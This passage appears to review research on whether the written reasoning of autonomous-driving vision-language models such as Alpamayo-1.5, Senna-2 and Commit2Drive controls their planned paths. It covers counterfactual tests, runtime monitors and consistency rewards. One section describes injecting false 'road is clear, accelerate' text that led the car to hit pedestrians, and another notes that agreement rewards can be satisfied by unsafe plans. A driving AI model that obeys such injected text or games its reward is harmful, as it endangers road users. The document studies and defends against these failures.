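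Correcting the ego history in a recording is difficult. If the car had not braked at 2 m/s² for the past second, it would now be travelling at 10 m/s instead of 8 and would be a metre closer to the crossing, so the recent images would need a new viewpoint. Other drivers may have reacted too, and a car ahead that braked for the pedestrian would still have its brake lights on. Researchers can avoid many of these problems by choosing moments before anyone has responded to the hazard, or by using a simulator to create matched scenes with and without it.

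## Hazards in simulation: stated reasons and actual braking

In October 2026, Cercola and colleagues used matched simulated scenes to find out why Alpamayo-1.5 sometimes fails to stop for an obstacle. The model's text often mentioned a stationary object in the lane, but 58.1% of its planned paths still entered the space the object occupied.

### Why a car might not brake

If the car at the crossing doesn't brake for the pedestrian, the fault could lie in the model's vision, its path generator or the connection between them. The model's internal representation of the images may contain no trace of the pedestrian, which Cercola and colleagues call a lack of availability. The path generator may lack sufficiency, meaning that it can't plan a suitable stop even with accurate information about where the pedestrian is. Or the model may represent the pedestrian and be able to stop, but the pedestrian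 has too little effect on the path. They call this lack of authority a perception–action binding gap. A collision rate doesn't show which fault an engineer needs to fix.

They define the authority of a hazard $h$ as the difference it makes to the planned paths when the ego history $e$ stays the same:

$$\Delta_h(e) = D\big(q(z(o_{h_1}, e)),\; q(z(o_{h_0}, e))\big).$$

$o_{h_1}$ and $o_{h_0}$ are the observations with and without the hazard, $z$ is everything the path generator reads, $q$ is the distribution of paths it produces, and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. In practice, the researchers used simpler measures, such as how far forward the car plans to travel. They call authority insufficient when the effect is small compared with that of another input and the planned path still leads to contact.

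### An obstacle and its empty twin

Nguyen and colleagues took their main scenes from the CARLA simulator. Each scene with an obstacle is paired with one that has the same site, lighting, motion and ego history but no obstacle. There are six kinds of obstacle, placed 8 to 30 metres ahead. The model generated six paths for each scene, and the researchers counted how many crossed the area the obstacle covers on the road. The crossing rate was 58.1% in 144 scenes at six sites and 65.0% in 91 scenes at six other sites with a different layout and appearance.

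The model's stored visual features clearly contained information about the obstacle. Using only those features, a simple linear classifier separated scenes with an obstacle from empty ones with an AUC of 0.998, meaning that it would correctly rank a pair of scenes, one of each kind, 99.8% of the time. Yet the model produced intruding paths in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres ahead. At 8 metres, most of the paths slowed almost to a stop, but too late.

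Some of these intrusions were unavoidable. The distances seem to be measured to the obstacle's centre, so a car 8 metres away may leave only about two metres between bumpers. When the researchers forced the model to brake, using the obstacle's exact position, 14.5% of paths at the first six sites still intruded, all of them at 8 metres. Probably no planner, then, could have avoided roughly a quarter of the original 58.1%. The scenes at 12 metres are better evidence of a fault, because forced braking prevented every intrusion there.

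These results are open-loop, so the model might still have stopped if it could have replanned while driving. Cercola and colleagues checked this in AlpaSim, which reconstructs recorded drives as scenes a model can drive through. They put a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 scenes, and the share of drives with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five. Stopping would have required braking at only 0.35 to 1.4 m/s², less than the 2 m/s² the human driver used at the crossing.

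An inserted vehicle might look artificial, so another test used a vehicle that was already driving ahead in the recording. In one run it drove on, and in the other it stopped at a place it had really passed through. The model never touched the moving vehicle in 38 scenes but hit the stopped one in 16. In 24 of the scenes, the car could avoid the stopped vehicle only by braking. It did slow down, by about 2 m/s compared with the run in which the other vehicle drove on, but still made contact in 13. (The other three contacts came from scenes where the car's usual path either missed the stopped vehicle or never reached it, so the division between the groups isn't perfectly clean.)

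Other driving models have similar trouble. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a planner entered in a driving challenge in AlpaSim. In early trials, the planner lost most of its points to at-fault collisions, mainly with slow or stationary vehicles for which its plan had not started to brake. Cercola and colleagues also tested Senna, which outputs a driving decision in words. Its decision was to slow or stop in 12% of cases both with and without a hazard, although its text frequently described the stopped vehicle.

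The evidence that Alpamayo-1.5 detects the hazard is weaker for the closed-loop collisions than for the CARLA scenes. The classifier trained on CARLA failed on AlpaSim's images. After retraining, it could tell a vehicle from an empty road but was less able to tell a stopped vehicle from a moving one, which is the distinction the planner needed in the test with the vehicle ahead. In some of the 13 contacts, Alpamayo-1.5 may therefore have failed to detect that the vehicle had stopped, rather than detecting it and failing to act.

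### When the text demands a stop

Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead sideways across the lane. The share of reasoning traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned travel distance increased by 0.41 metres.

The text and the path clearly responded differently to the same change, but the small change in distance is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. Most plans at 8 metres were already braking almost to a stop, so they had little room to get shorter. A car is also much longer than it is wide, so if its centre stayed in the same place, turning it sideways moved its nearest edge more than a metre farther away. A planner that responded well to the obstacle's shape could reasonably have driven a little farther. The model seems to have braked for the vehicle in both cases but mentioned stopping in only one. Cercola and colleagues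 treat the test only as supporting evidence, because turning the vehicle changes the images as well as the text.

They isolated the effect of the text by swapping traces among 120 clips of real driving. This changed the planned distance less than any other edit they tried. Manalu and colleagues had also found that swapping a sentence moved Alpamayo-1.5's path much less than blanking the cameras did. But the clips were not chosen for their hazards, and traces from routine driving often recommend similar actions, so many of the swaps may have barely changed the meaning. Swapping "stop" and "keep speed" traces in the CARLA scenes would have been a harder test.

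### How much does the ego history decide?

On the same 120 clips, removing the ego history changed the planned forward distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. In a second set of 120 clips, which NVIDIA had flagged as unusual because of roadworks, crowds or odd driving, the ratio was about twelve. The cameras had relatively more influence on steering.

These ratios exaggerate the problem. Even an ideal planner would depend heavily on knowing the car's speed, and blanking the cameras would have little effect on its plan when nothing in view requires a change of speed.

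A comparison on 273 moments from real recordings has a similar weakness. Each had a stationary object 8 to 45 metres ahead. The planned distance correlated at 0.645 with the car's speed and at only 0.009 with the distance to the object. However, most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and Cercola and colleagues note that none of them required braking. A careful human driver would mostly have ignored the distance to them too.

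The paired scenes avoid this objection because the obstacle is in the way and the ego history is the same in both. They also suggest how the shortcut causes harm. The history shows a car approaching at its normal speed, and in ordinary recordings such a car nearly always continues at that speed.

### Correcting the path while the model generates it

Cercola and colleagues then tested whether Alpamayo-1.5 could brake safely without retraining. They added a correction to each of the steps in which its path generator refines a path:

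$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \delta\, v(x, t, c) - \eta(t)\, \nabla E(x, s).$$

Here $x$ is the unfinished path and $t$ is how far the refinement has progressed. The term with $v$ is the network's refinement, based on its usual inputs $c$ and scaled by the step size $\delta$. The last term pushes the path towards a lower penalty $E$, with a strength $\eta(t)$ that rises and then falls during refinement. The penalty depends on $s$, a description of the obstacle, and grows when the path goes beyond a safe stopping distance. This is the distance to the obstacle's centre minus half the obstacle's length, the length of the front part of the car and a safety margin. If the centre is 26 metres away and the three subtracted lengths are 2, 4 and 2 metres, the car should stop within 18 metres.

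The correction adds 3.8 milliseconds to a planning cycle of 2.3 seconds. The table compares results with no correction, with an obstacle position estimated from the model's own visual features, and with the exact position from the simulator. The ranges cover three ways of estimating that position.

| Test | No correction | Estimated position | Exact position |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, first six sites: paths that intrude | 58.1% | 13.4–16.3% | 14.5% |
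| CARLA, six other sites: paths that intrude | 65.0% | 11.7–28.6% | 6.0% |
| AlpaSim, braking required: contacts | 13 of 24 | – | 0 of 24 |

With the exact position, the car stopped short of the other vehicle in all 24 AlpaSim scenes. This is a large improvement, though with so few scenes the true contact rate could still be as high as about 12%.

The researchers conclude that the generator could already brake safely without the correction. The uncorrected results are better evidence for this than the corrected ones, because a strong enough correction could make almost any generator produce a stop. Without the correction, 20.1% of the paths at the first six sites covered less than 8 metres.

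The corrected car was also very cautious. In the AlpaSim scenes, its closest approach to the stopped vehicle was typically 18 metres. On the 273 real moments, the correction made the planned distance depend on the distance to the object (a correlation of 0.678) and much less on the car's speed (0.177). Cercola and colleagues say this restores the right dependence. But most of these objects were parked at the kerb, so the corrected model was apparently planning to stop behind vehicles it could have passed.

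This happened because the correction was always on. A usable version would have to determine both when and where to brake, and find the obstacle without help from the simulator. The best estimate from the model's own features came from a small network that preserved each feature's position in the image. It reduced intrusions at the unfamiliar CARLA sites to 11.7% without shortening plans on clear roads, but nobody has made this work in AlpaSim.

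The model's text was only a moderately good trigger. In a separate set of scenes, a trigger that fired when the trace contained a call for caution caught 55% of the cases that needed braking and gave false alarms in 15% of normal ones. A visual detector caught 71%, with 11% false alarms. Together they caught 87%, so the text contained some information that the detector missed. Adding the text to a stronger visual detector, however, raised the share of hazards caught by only 0.9 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 16.7 points.

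### Real obstacles and the text "road is clear"

A false explanation can be more dangerous than one the model doesn't use. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in the CARLA simulator and, at every step, replaced Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason with an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear. The obstacles remained visible in the camera images.

| Obstacle | Crashes with the model's own text | Crashes with the false text |
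|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | None | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre | None | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | None | 0 of 4 |

The same instruction had made no measurable difference to how far the car travelled on an empty road, but here it prevented braking that the model would otherwise have done. As with the invented obstacles, small effects on individual plans probably added up.

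Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to visual salience, arguing that text can override the images only when the obstacle doesn't stand out much. Four runs at each position are far too few to tell whether the pedestrian's position mattered. There were seven crashes in eight runs with pedestrians and none in four with the car, a difference that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But cars and pedestrians differ in more than size. Stopped cars are probably much more common in the model's training data than people standing in the lane, so the model may have learned a stronger response to cars. Comparing a pedestrian with an unfamiliar object the size of a car would be a better test. The simulated images may also have exaggerated the influence of the text, as in the team's other tests.

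Alpamayo-1.5 stopped every time in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues when it kept its own text, but it often didn't stop in those by Cercola and colleagues. One likely reason is the way the model approached the obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues let it drive up to a single obstacle on a quiet road, where it tended to brake early. Its falling speed then entered the ego history and supported further braking. In the paired CARLA scenes, the obstacle is already close and the history shows no reaction to it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model also hit vehicles that it first met 40 metres away in AlpaSim. Whether Alpamayo-1.5 stops for a hazard evidently depends a good deal on the scene and simulator, so 58.1% is not an estimate of how often it would crash on the road.

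Theodoridis and colleagues inserted five fixed traces into scenes with added hazards and found that the text affected Alpamayo 2 less than Alpamayo-1.5.

### Working out the consequences outside the driving model

Separate software can answer counterfactual questions for a driving model, as in *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026). The paper's driver, Jev, is a language model that picks from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Every half-second it chooses to change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. It reads the true positions and speeds of nearby vehicles instead of camera images, so it is not a VLA.

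Before each choice, a small language model predicts how up to nine vehicles would move over the next two seconds under each available action. Ordinary code then checks these movements for collisions, calculates the shortest time to collision, and labels an action "danger" if that time is below 1.5 seconds. Jev receives the predicted result of every action and an instruction to avoid those marked as a collision or danger whenever a safe one exists.

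Qu and colleagues tested this on simulated motorway merging, with two cars in each of 50 scenes under five passenger requests. This gave 500 car-episodes, where a car-episode is one car's drive through one scene under one request. They also replayed real motorway traffic, in which other drivers followed their recordings until they had to react to the car. The table shows the share of car-episodes that ended in a collision.

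| What Jev reads before choosing | Simulated merging | Replayed real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the scene | 26.0% | 48.2% |
| Consequences, if other drivers keep a constant speed and heading | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Consequences predicted by the language model | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Consequences from a copy of the simulator | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The language model's predictions were no safer than the constant-speed forecast, since the differences between them were well within chance. But the constant-speed forecast often wrongly marked slowing down as dangerous, because it assumes that a following driver will never brake. In simulated merging, the car stopped for all 100 requests to stop when using the language model's predictions, but for only 90 when using the constant-speed forecast.

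Most of the safety gain therefore came from calculating the consequences and giving them to the decision-maker. Jev followed the instruction in 98.7% of the merging decisions that offered a safe action. Two general-purpose language models given the same predictions also collided rarely, in 2.2% and 0.6% of car-episodes. The language model choosing an action has little left to reason about once code has marked the dangerous ones. The comparison slightly favours the predictions, because they used the other automated car's intended speed and lane, which the plain description lacked.

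This is similar to the correction to Alpamayo-1.5. In both systems, code calculates the danger from exact positions and feeds the result directly into the choice of action. Both would be harder to build with positions estimated from cameras, and choosing among Jev's five actions avoids much of the difficulty of planning a path.

### Do better counterfactual answers go with fewer collisions?

No published study appears to have scored a driving model's counterfactual answers, let the model drive in the same scenes, and checked whether it crashed less where its answers were right, although several come close.

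Wang and colleagues report counterfactual scores and open-loop collision rates for five versions of their OmniDrive planner. The version with the most precise answers (53.7%) had the lowest collision rate (1.90%), but the version with the least precise answers (45.6%) collided less often (4.43%) than two of the others. The correlation between the two measures across the five versions is about −0.6, with a 95% interval from −0.97 to 0.62, so the data are compatible with a very strong link or none. The versions also process images differently, which could affect answers and paths separately.

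Zhang and colleagues checked the outcomes that their trained VeriDrive planner predicted for alternative actions, and every one agreed with the rule checker. This 100% score is the same for every scene, so it can't help predict which scenes will end in a collision. Tian and colleagues counted collisions on the scenes they used for questions, but scored the written answers as a whole and did not report the accuracy of the counterfactual ones. Chembu and colleagues scored counterfactual answers in detail, but measured the plans by displacement error and direction of change, not by collisions.

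*DriveHierarchy* (2026) compares the question scores of 15 vision-language models with their scores in closed-loop driving. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.66 for questions about what is in the scene, 0.60 for questions that combine several views or moments, and 0.42 for reasoning questions. With only 15 models, the last figure can't be statistically distinguished from zero, and its difference from the other two may be due to chance. The reasoning questions are about what another road user will do next or what order some images belong in, so none is counterfactual. The driving also takes place in different scenes from those in the questions.

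The same study also trained one model on particular skills and then let it drive. Its driving score rose from 0.9 to 4.6 after training on questions about what others will do, to 4.9 after training on distances and locating objects, and to 5.2 after training on combining views and spatial relations. All of these scores are low (the best of the 15 models reached 12.6). The similar gains suggest that the model benefited from driving-related practice in general rather than from learning to predict consequences.

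The paired scenes that Cercola and colleagues built would suit a direct test. Before each drive, researchers could ask the model what would happen if it kept its speed, then compare collisions after right and wrong answers. They would need to account for how hard each scene is, since a vehicle hidden by glare could cause both a wrong answer and a crash. One way is to ask about the same vehicle at several distances, keeping the approach speed the same.

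## Consistency checks as warnings and as training signals

If a driving model writes "yield to the pedestrian" and plans a path that holds 10 m/s, at least one of its outputs is wrong. Software can detect this conflict before the car reaches the crossing, without editing the scene or working out which output is wrong. Developers can also reward a model during training for avoiding such conflicts. Either use could make driving safer, even though agreement between the text and the plan doesn't show that the text influenced the plan.

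These checks concern only the scene the car is in, so they don't test counterfactual consistency. A model may write "slowing for the pedestrian" and slow down in every recorded scene with a pedestrian, yet still slow down when the pedestrian is removed from the scene.

### Measuring a manoeuvre from the lane

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, built a monitor that compares Alpamayo-1.5's text with its planned path. Because a bend in the road can hide or mimic a manoeuvre, the monitor measures the path from the lane:

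1. It uses a detailed map to list the routes the car could follow from its current position.
2. It picks the route that fits the planned path best, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared sideways distances.
3. It converts each planned position into a distance along that route and an offset from the centre of the lane.
4. A language model, called the judge, reads the text, the path and the offsets, and scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

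In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text called for a nudge to the left around a bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the lane bent right. Relative to the lane's centre, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as the text required. A judge that had only the coordinates wrongly flagged the path as a mismatch, but accepted it once it had the offsets from the lane centre. The endpoint test that Manalu and colleagues used would also have counted this path as a mismatch.

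Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of text and path in the AlpaSim simulator. Annotators first checked whether each text fitted the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. A third of the texts failed, mostly because they contained something the images didn't support. Of the 100 pairs whose text passed, the annotators found 26 in which the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. They judged nine of the 100 paths unsafe. The table compares several versions of the monitor on these 100 pairs.

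| Evidence and judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no judge | 9 | 13 | 2 | 0.002 s |
| Coordinates, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 5 | – |
| Lane offsets, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | – |
| Lane offsets, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Lane offsets, Jev | 23 | 22 | 7 | 0.10 s |

Seven of the 26 mismatched plans were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 matching ones (3%), a gap that chance would produce only about once in a thousand times. "Unsafe" means that an annotator expected the path to create a hazard, not that the car crashed. One person labelled most of the pairs for both agreement and safety, so one judgement may have influenced the other.

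Used as a safety alarm, the best version flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans and 18 of the 91 safe ones. A simple monitor that raises an alarm whenever another road user is within two seconds' reach flagged four of the unsafe plans and 33 of the safe ones. The text therefore seems to add useful information, although better monitors that ignore it might perform as well.

Speed is an obstacle because Alpamayo-1.5 can produce ten plans a second, and only Jev, the model that picked driving actions in the study by Qu and colleagues, came close to keeping up. Jev raised a false alarm on 30% of the matching plans. Waiting for two alarms in a row would help, since a mismatch in one plan may vanish in the next. With a small open model as the judge, this raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

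A larger weakness is that people had removed the unreliable texts beforehand. The original 150 pairs included 17 unsafe plans, so the monitor was never tested on the texts for eight of them. Comparing text and path also can't expose a perception error that affects both, such as an overlooked pedestrian.

A consistency check can miss an unsafe plan even when the text is right. In a separate set of 15 unsafe plans with reliable texts, hand-picked from hazardous scenes, five matched their texts. Yu and colleagues also tested the monitor only on stored plans. They did not let an alarm stop the car or trigger a new plan, so their results don't show that the monitor would prevent crashes.

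### Correcting the text before the plan

A monitor like this needs another check that the text fits the scene. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, describe one, called TRUST, which reads the camera images and the unfinished text but never the path. After each token, it estimates

$$V(o, r_1, \dots, r_t) = P(\text{the finished text will be correct} \mid o, r_1, \dots, r_t),$$

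where $o$ is the observation and $r_1, \dots, r_t$ are the tokens so far. The estimate comes from a separate four-billion-parameter model. It learned from 49,303 of Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning traces, which a larger model had labelled as correct or incorrect. A trace counted as correct only if its claims fitted the images and its proposed behaviour was appropriate.

If the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST steers the text. It takes the ten most likely next tokens and changes their probabilities to

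$$P'(w) \propto P(w)\, \exp\{\beta\,(g(w) - \bar g)\}.$$

$P(w)$ is the driving model's probability for token $w$, $g(w)$ is the estimated log-odds of a correct text if $w$ comes next, $\bar g$ is the average of $g$ over the ten tokens, and $\beta$ sets the strength. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a stopped vehicle that did not exist. With steering, it wrote that it would stop for the stop sign ahead.

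On 730 new traces, TRUST caught 86.4% of the incorrect ones and raised false alarms on 10.3% of the correct ones. Steering increased the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. These figures probably overstate performance somewhat, because the same judging procedure produced the labels for training and testing. With a different judge on 100 scenes, the share of correct traces rose from 67.8% to 79.5%, and TRUST caught 71.2% of the incorrect ones.

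The effect on driving is less clear. Over 888 simulated clips, the share with a collision fell from 16.22% to 15.32%, which could be chance. In the 300 clips where the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded drive, it fell from 15.33% to 10.67% (46 collisions to 32), a statistically significant drop. Collisions in the other 588 clips therefore rose slightly, from 98 to 104.

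The clips were chosen because the first run went badly, so even an unchanged model would tend to do better on a second run. Repeating the unsteered runs would have shown how much better. Some evidence suggests that luck wasn't the whole explanation. When Karnik and colleagues instead sampled four complete traces and used the one TRUST rated highest, the collision rate in the hard clips stayed at 15.33%.

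TRUST changes only what the driving model writes, not its weights, so if the drop in collisions is real, the text caused it. This is more direct evidence that the text affects driving than a comparison of two differently trained models can give. But it doesn't show that the text helped because it was correct. Steering more than doubled the statements about braking in the hard clips, from 2,701 to 6,066, and the car slowed more after them. Adding braking sentences without regard to the scene might have prevented some of the same collisions. TRUST also makes each planning step take about 81% longer.

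Karnik and colleagues found no such benefit with DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. Steering raised the accuracy of the model's statements about whether the arm was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%. Correcting a model's text can help only if the text affects what the model does.

### What a reward for agreement teaches

Training can change whether a model acts on its text. In *Alpamayo-R1*'s final training stage, the reward for agreement depends only on whether the planned path matches the behaviour in the text. A plan could earn this reward by braking too gently for the pedestrian, or by holding its speed after the incorrect text "the crossing is clear". Other parts of the reward, for the quality of the reasoning and the path, have to discourage both mistakes.

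*Alpamayo-R1* explains that the language model learns to write paths as tokens during training, partly because reinforcement learning can adjust these directly. On the road, the separate path generator produces the path, so agreement learned with the token paths may carry over only partly to driving.

Yu and colleagues reconstructed this reward as a set of fixed rules, which caught only nine of 26 mismatches. That result may understate how well the reward worked, because Alpamayo-1.5 had already been through similar training, which may have removed most of the mismatches that simple rules can detect. The training still left plenty of disagreement, since all 26 mismatches occurred after it.

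*DriveMA* (2026) reports that adding a reward for agreement between the stated meta-action and the path raised that agreement from 88.50% to 98.80%. The test used the same formula as the reward, so the increase partly measures how well training optimized that reward. Agreement was 91.31% before reinforcement learning, so training on the other rewards alone had slightly reduced it.

In *WorkDrive* (2026), a model for driving through roadworks, the reward for this stage is a formatting score multiplied by a score for how well the stated manoeuvre matches the curve of the planned path. Neither score depends on safety, so a model could earn the full reward by stating that it will swerve into the barriers and then planning that path. Earlier training makes this unlikely.

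Chembu and colleagues, who suspect that rewarding agreement damages a model's causal answers, suggest grading counterfactual consistency and the ability to ignore distractors instead.

### Better paths without better explanations

In Foutter and colleagues' comparison of 200 driving samples, reinforcement learning often improved Alpamayo's paths without improving its explanations, but the results differed somewhat for steering and speed. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the model trained this way also had better text than the earlier model. Accuracy along the road improved whether or not the text fitted the scene, provided the two models' texts were similar. The earlier model had better paths in only one group, where the texts differed and neither fitted the scene.

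The annotator only compared outputs, so the comparison doesn't rule out that better text helped in some scenes. There was also only one annotator, and splitting the 200 samples into several groups must have left some groups small.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic called Pinocchio to reward agreement at other points as well as at the final decision. It checks for agreement within each of the five pairs in their definition of a consistent trace, from the scene and its description to the justification and the path. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, supplied the training labels, which matched the majority view of four human annotators in 87–95% of cases, depending on the pair. On 250 new examples, Pinocchio agreed with Gemini about 87% of the time overall, but only 78–81% for the two pairs that depend most on understanding the scene.

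The researchers trained several copies of one planner with different rewards on about 100,000 scenarios from the United States, then tested them on about 20,000 from Germany. A trace counts as consistent in the table only if Gemini accepted all five pairs.

| Reward | Displacement error | Consistent traces | Description fits scene | Path fits meta-action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% |
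| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% |
| Path accuracy, with swapped reasoning | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 73.4% |
| Similarity to expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% |

The published faithfulness gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point increases in the share of consistent traces, compared with planners rewarded for expert-like reasoning and for path accuracy, respectively. The larger gain is too large to be due to chance in a test of this size. But Gemini scored the results and was also used to train Pinocchio to assign rewards, so part of the gain may come from learning to match Gemini's scoring.

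Pinocchio's planner also described the scene less accurately than the planner rewarded for expert-like reasoning. It led because its paths matched its descriptions better. A planner can score higher on this measure by following its own descriptions more closely, even when they are less accurate, and that is not obviously safer.

The paths did not improve either. Their error was about 4% higher than with the path-accuracy reward alone, and they were not tested in closed loop. The table also suggests that improving the paths can make the traces more consistent. Rewarding path accuracy alone raised the share of consistent traces from 27.7% to 43.4%, perhaps because a plan closer to the human driver's is easier to describe correctly.

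The reward with swapped reasoning is the closest of these to training on counterfactuals, since it evaluates a trace by replacing it with stored ones. It had almost no effect on either measure. This result is discouraging, though a different way of making the swaps might work better.

### Sixty-six scenes with an added hazard

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations, so they added hazards to 66 of the German scenes. These included a fire on the road, a car coming the wrong way and a falling cyclist. Gemini drew the hazards and judged whether each model's text and path were appropriate responses to them. For the strictest score, both had to be appropriate and the text had to give the hazard as the reason.

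| Model | Text responded | Path responded | Both, for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained for expert-like reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained for path accuracy | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The reported 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo-1.5 comes from the last column, where 7.6% is five scenes and 4.6% is three. A difference of two scenes is no evidence that one model responds better than the other.

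The paths are slightly more informative. The path responded in 21 scenes for the planner trained with Pinocchio and in 10 for Alpamayo-1.5. That difference is probably not due to chance, but the two models differ in much more than the critic. The fairer comparison is with the planner trained for path accuracy, whose path responded in 16 scenes, and a difference of five scenes could easily be chance.

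This test comes closer to measuring counterfactual consistency than the ordinary agreement scores do, because it changes the scene and checks whether both outputs change to match. The planner trained with Pinocchio produced consistent traces in 61.4% of ordinary scenes. In the edited scenes, its path changed in response to the hazard 21 times, but the text gave the right reason in only five of those cases. Some of the difference may be due to the edited images being machine-drawn and unfamiliar to the planner. Even so, high agreement on ordinary scenes evidently does not guarantee that text and path will change together.

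### Senna-2: agreement and collisions at each stage

*Senna-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) redesigned Senna, the driving model whose decisions had not responded to hazards in the tests by Cercola and colleagues. In Senna-2, a language model picks a speed and a direction in words, and a separate planner produces the path. An adapter passes the planner a numerical code for the decision and information from the language model's internal state.

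Training has three stages. In the first, the language model and the planner both learn from human driving. In the second, a program converts each planned path into a decision and compares it with the language model's. Only examples where the two decisions differ are used for further training, and both parts learn from what the human driver did in them. In the third, the model drives in simulated copies of risky real scenes. The planner learns to avoid short times to collision and needless slowness, and the language model then learns to name the decision that fits the improved path.

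The table gives agreement as an F1 score, where 1 is perfect, and the share of 256 simulated clips in which the model was at fault for a collision.

| Version | Agreement | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Senna | 0.637 | 11.1% |
| Senna-2 after stage one | 0.701 | 14.4% |
| Senna-2 after stage two | 0.764 | 11.8% |
| Senna-2 after stage three | 0.760 | 7.7% |

Agreement clearly rose compared with Senna. Driving probably improved too, but the drop from 11.1% to 7.7% is only a change from about 28 clips to 20, which could be due to chance.

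There is much less evidence that agreement caused the improvement. The largest fall in collisions came in stage three, when agreement did not rise. After stage one, Senna-2 had higher agreement than Senna but more collisions. Only stage two fits the causal claim well, because agreement rose as collisions fell. But in that stage the model also got extra practice on examples it had found difficult.

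In stage three, the language model learns to match the planner. A high agreement score could therefore come from the language model predicting the planner well, rather than from the planner following the language model's decisions. Song, Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that the planner follows them. When they set the decision to accelerate, keep speed or decelerate on an empty simulated road, the car's speed changed to match. This shows that the decision can influence the path on a clear road, but not that it determines the path near a hazard.

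### Commit2Drive: making the decision bind

The team behind VeriDrive went further in a November 2026 model. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, define each decision so that a program can read it from any path. For a path over three seconds with starting speed $v_0$ and final speed $v_{\text{end}}$, in metres per second, the rule is

$$\Phi(a) = \begin{cases} \text{stop} & \text{if } v_{\text{end}} < 0.5 \\ \text{slow} & \text{if } v_{\text{end}} - v_0 < -1 \\ \text{accelerate} & \text{if } v_{\text{end}} - v_0 > 1 \\ \text{keep} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

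and the topmost line that applies gives the answer. Each decision also has a target value, which is a stopping distance for "stop" and a final speed for the others. At the crossing, braking at 1 m/s² and at 3 m/s² both count as "slow", but their targets are 7 m/s and 1 m/s.

A lookup table and a small network turn the decision, its target and the current speed into a numerical code for the planner. The code contains nothing from the language model's internal state, so the planner can't use it to get information that the stated decision leaves out. But the planner still receives its own information about the scene. In ordinary recordings, each scene comes with one decision and one path, so a planner can reproduce the path from the scene and ignore the decision.

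Zhang and colleagues prevent this with counterfactual examples. A program takes the human driver's route and changes its timing, so that the same scene has one path for stopping, another for slowing and so on. It drops versions in which the car would hit another road user or break certain traffic rules. Since the remaining versions share the same scene, the planner can determine which path to produce only from the decision.

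This links the plan closely to the decision. In closed-loop tests on ten routes, Commit2Drive's stated decision differed from its planned speed in 1.8% of frames, compared with 83.5% for MindDrive, the model it builds on. The 83.5% overstates MindDrive's problem, because phrases such as "maintain a slow speed" have to be sorted into four categories. When the comparison covered only whether the car would yield, the rates were 0.8% for Commit2Drive and 19.8% for MindDrive.

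Forcing a different decision is the more convincing test because it gives evidence of whether the decision causes the path, not just whether the two agree. Commit2Drive's path followed the forced decision in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27–30% for MindDrive's. This evidence covers only speed, and the car's steering still follows the navigation command.

It is harder to tell whether the link improves driving. Commit2Drive's driving score was 78.50 on Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark. MindDrive's published score is 78.04, but Zhang and colleagues measured 73.24 when they ran it themselves. Commit2Drive's advantage, which they describe as small, is therefore about half a point or about five points, depending on which MindDrive score is used. They also removed parts of the method one at a time, before the final round of reinforcement learning.

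| Version | Decision differs from plan | Driving score | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.0% | 76.5 | 50.0% |
| Without the consistency training terms | 8.0% | 75.6 | 48.6% |
| Without the coded decision | 15.0% | 75.2 | 48.2% |
| Without counterfactual examples | 25.0% | 73.6 | 46.8% |

More disagreement goes with worse driving in every row, as expected if agreement helps. But the whole range is 2.9 points, less than the 4.8-point difference between the two measurements of MindDrive. The counterfactual examples also add training data, which could improve the planner whether or not it follows decisions.

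A model can also drive well when its statements often disagree with its plans. SimLingo, which learned from a different dataset, had a driving score of 85.07 even though its statements differed from its plans in 49.3% of frames. Its statements would also have been more useful to a passenger reading them, because they differed from the car's actual motion in 21.0% of frames, compared with 52.4% for Commit2Drive. Commit2Drive replans at every step, so a decision that binds one plan may be replaced before the car has carried it out.

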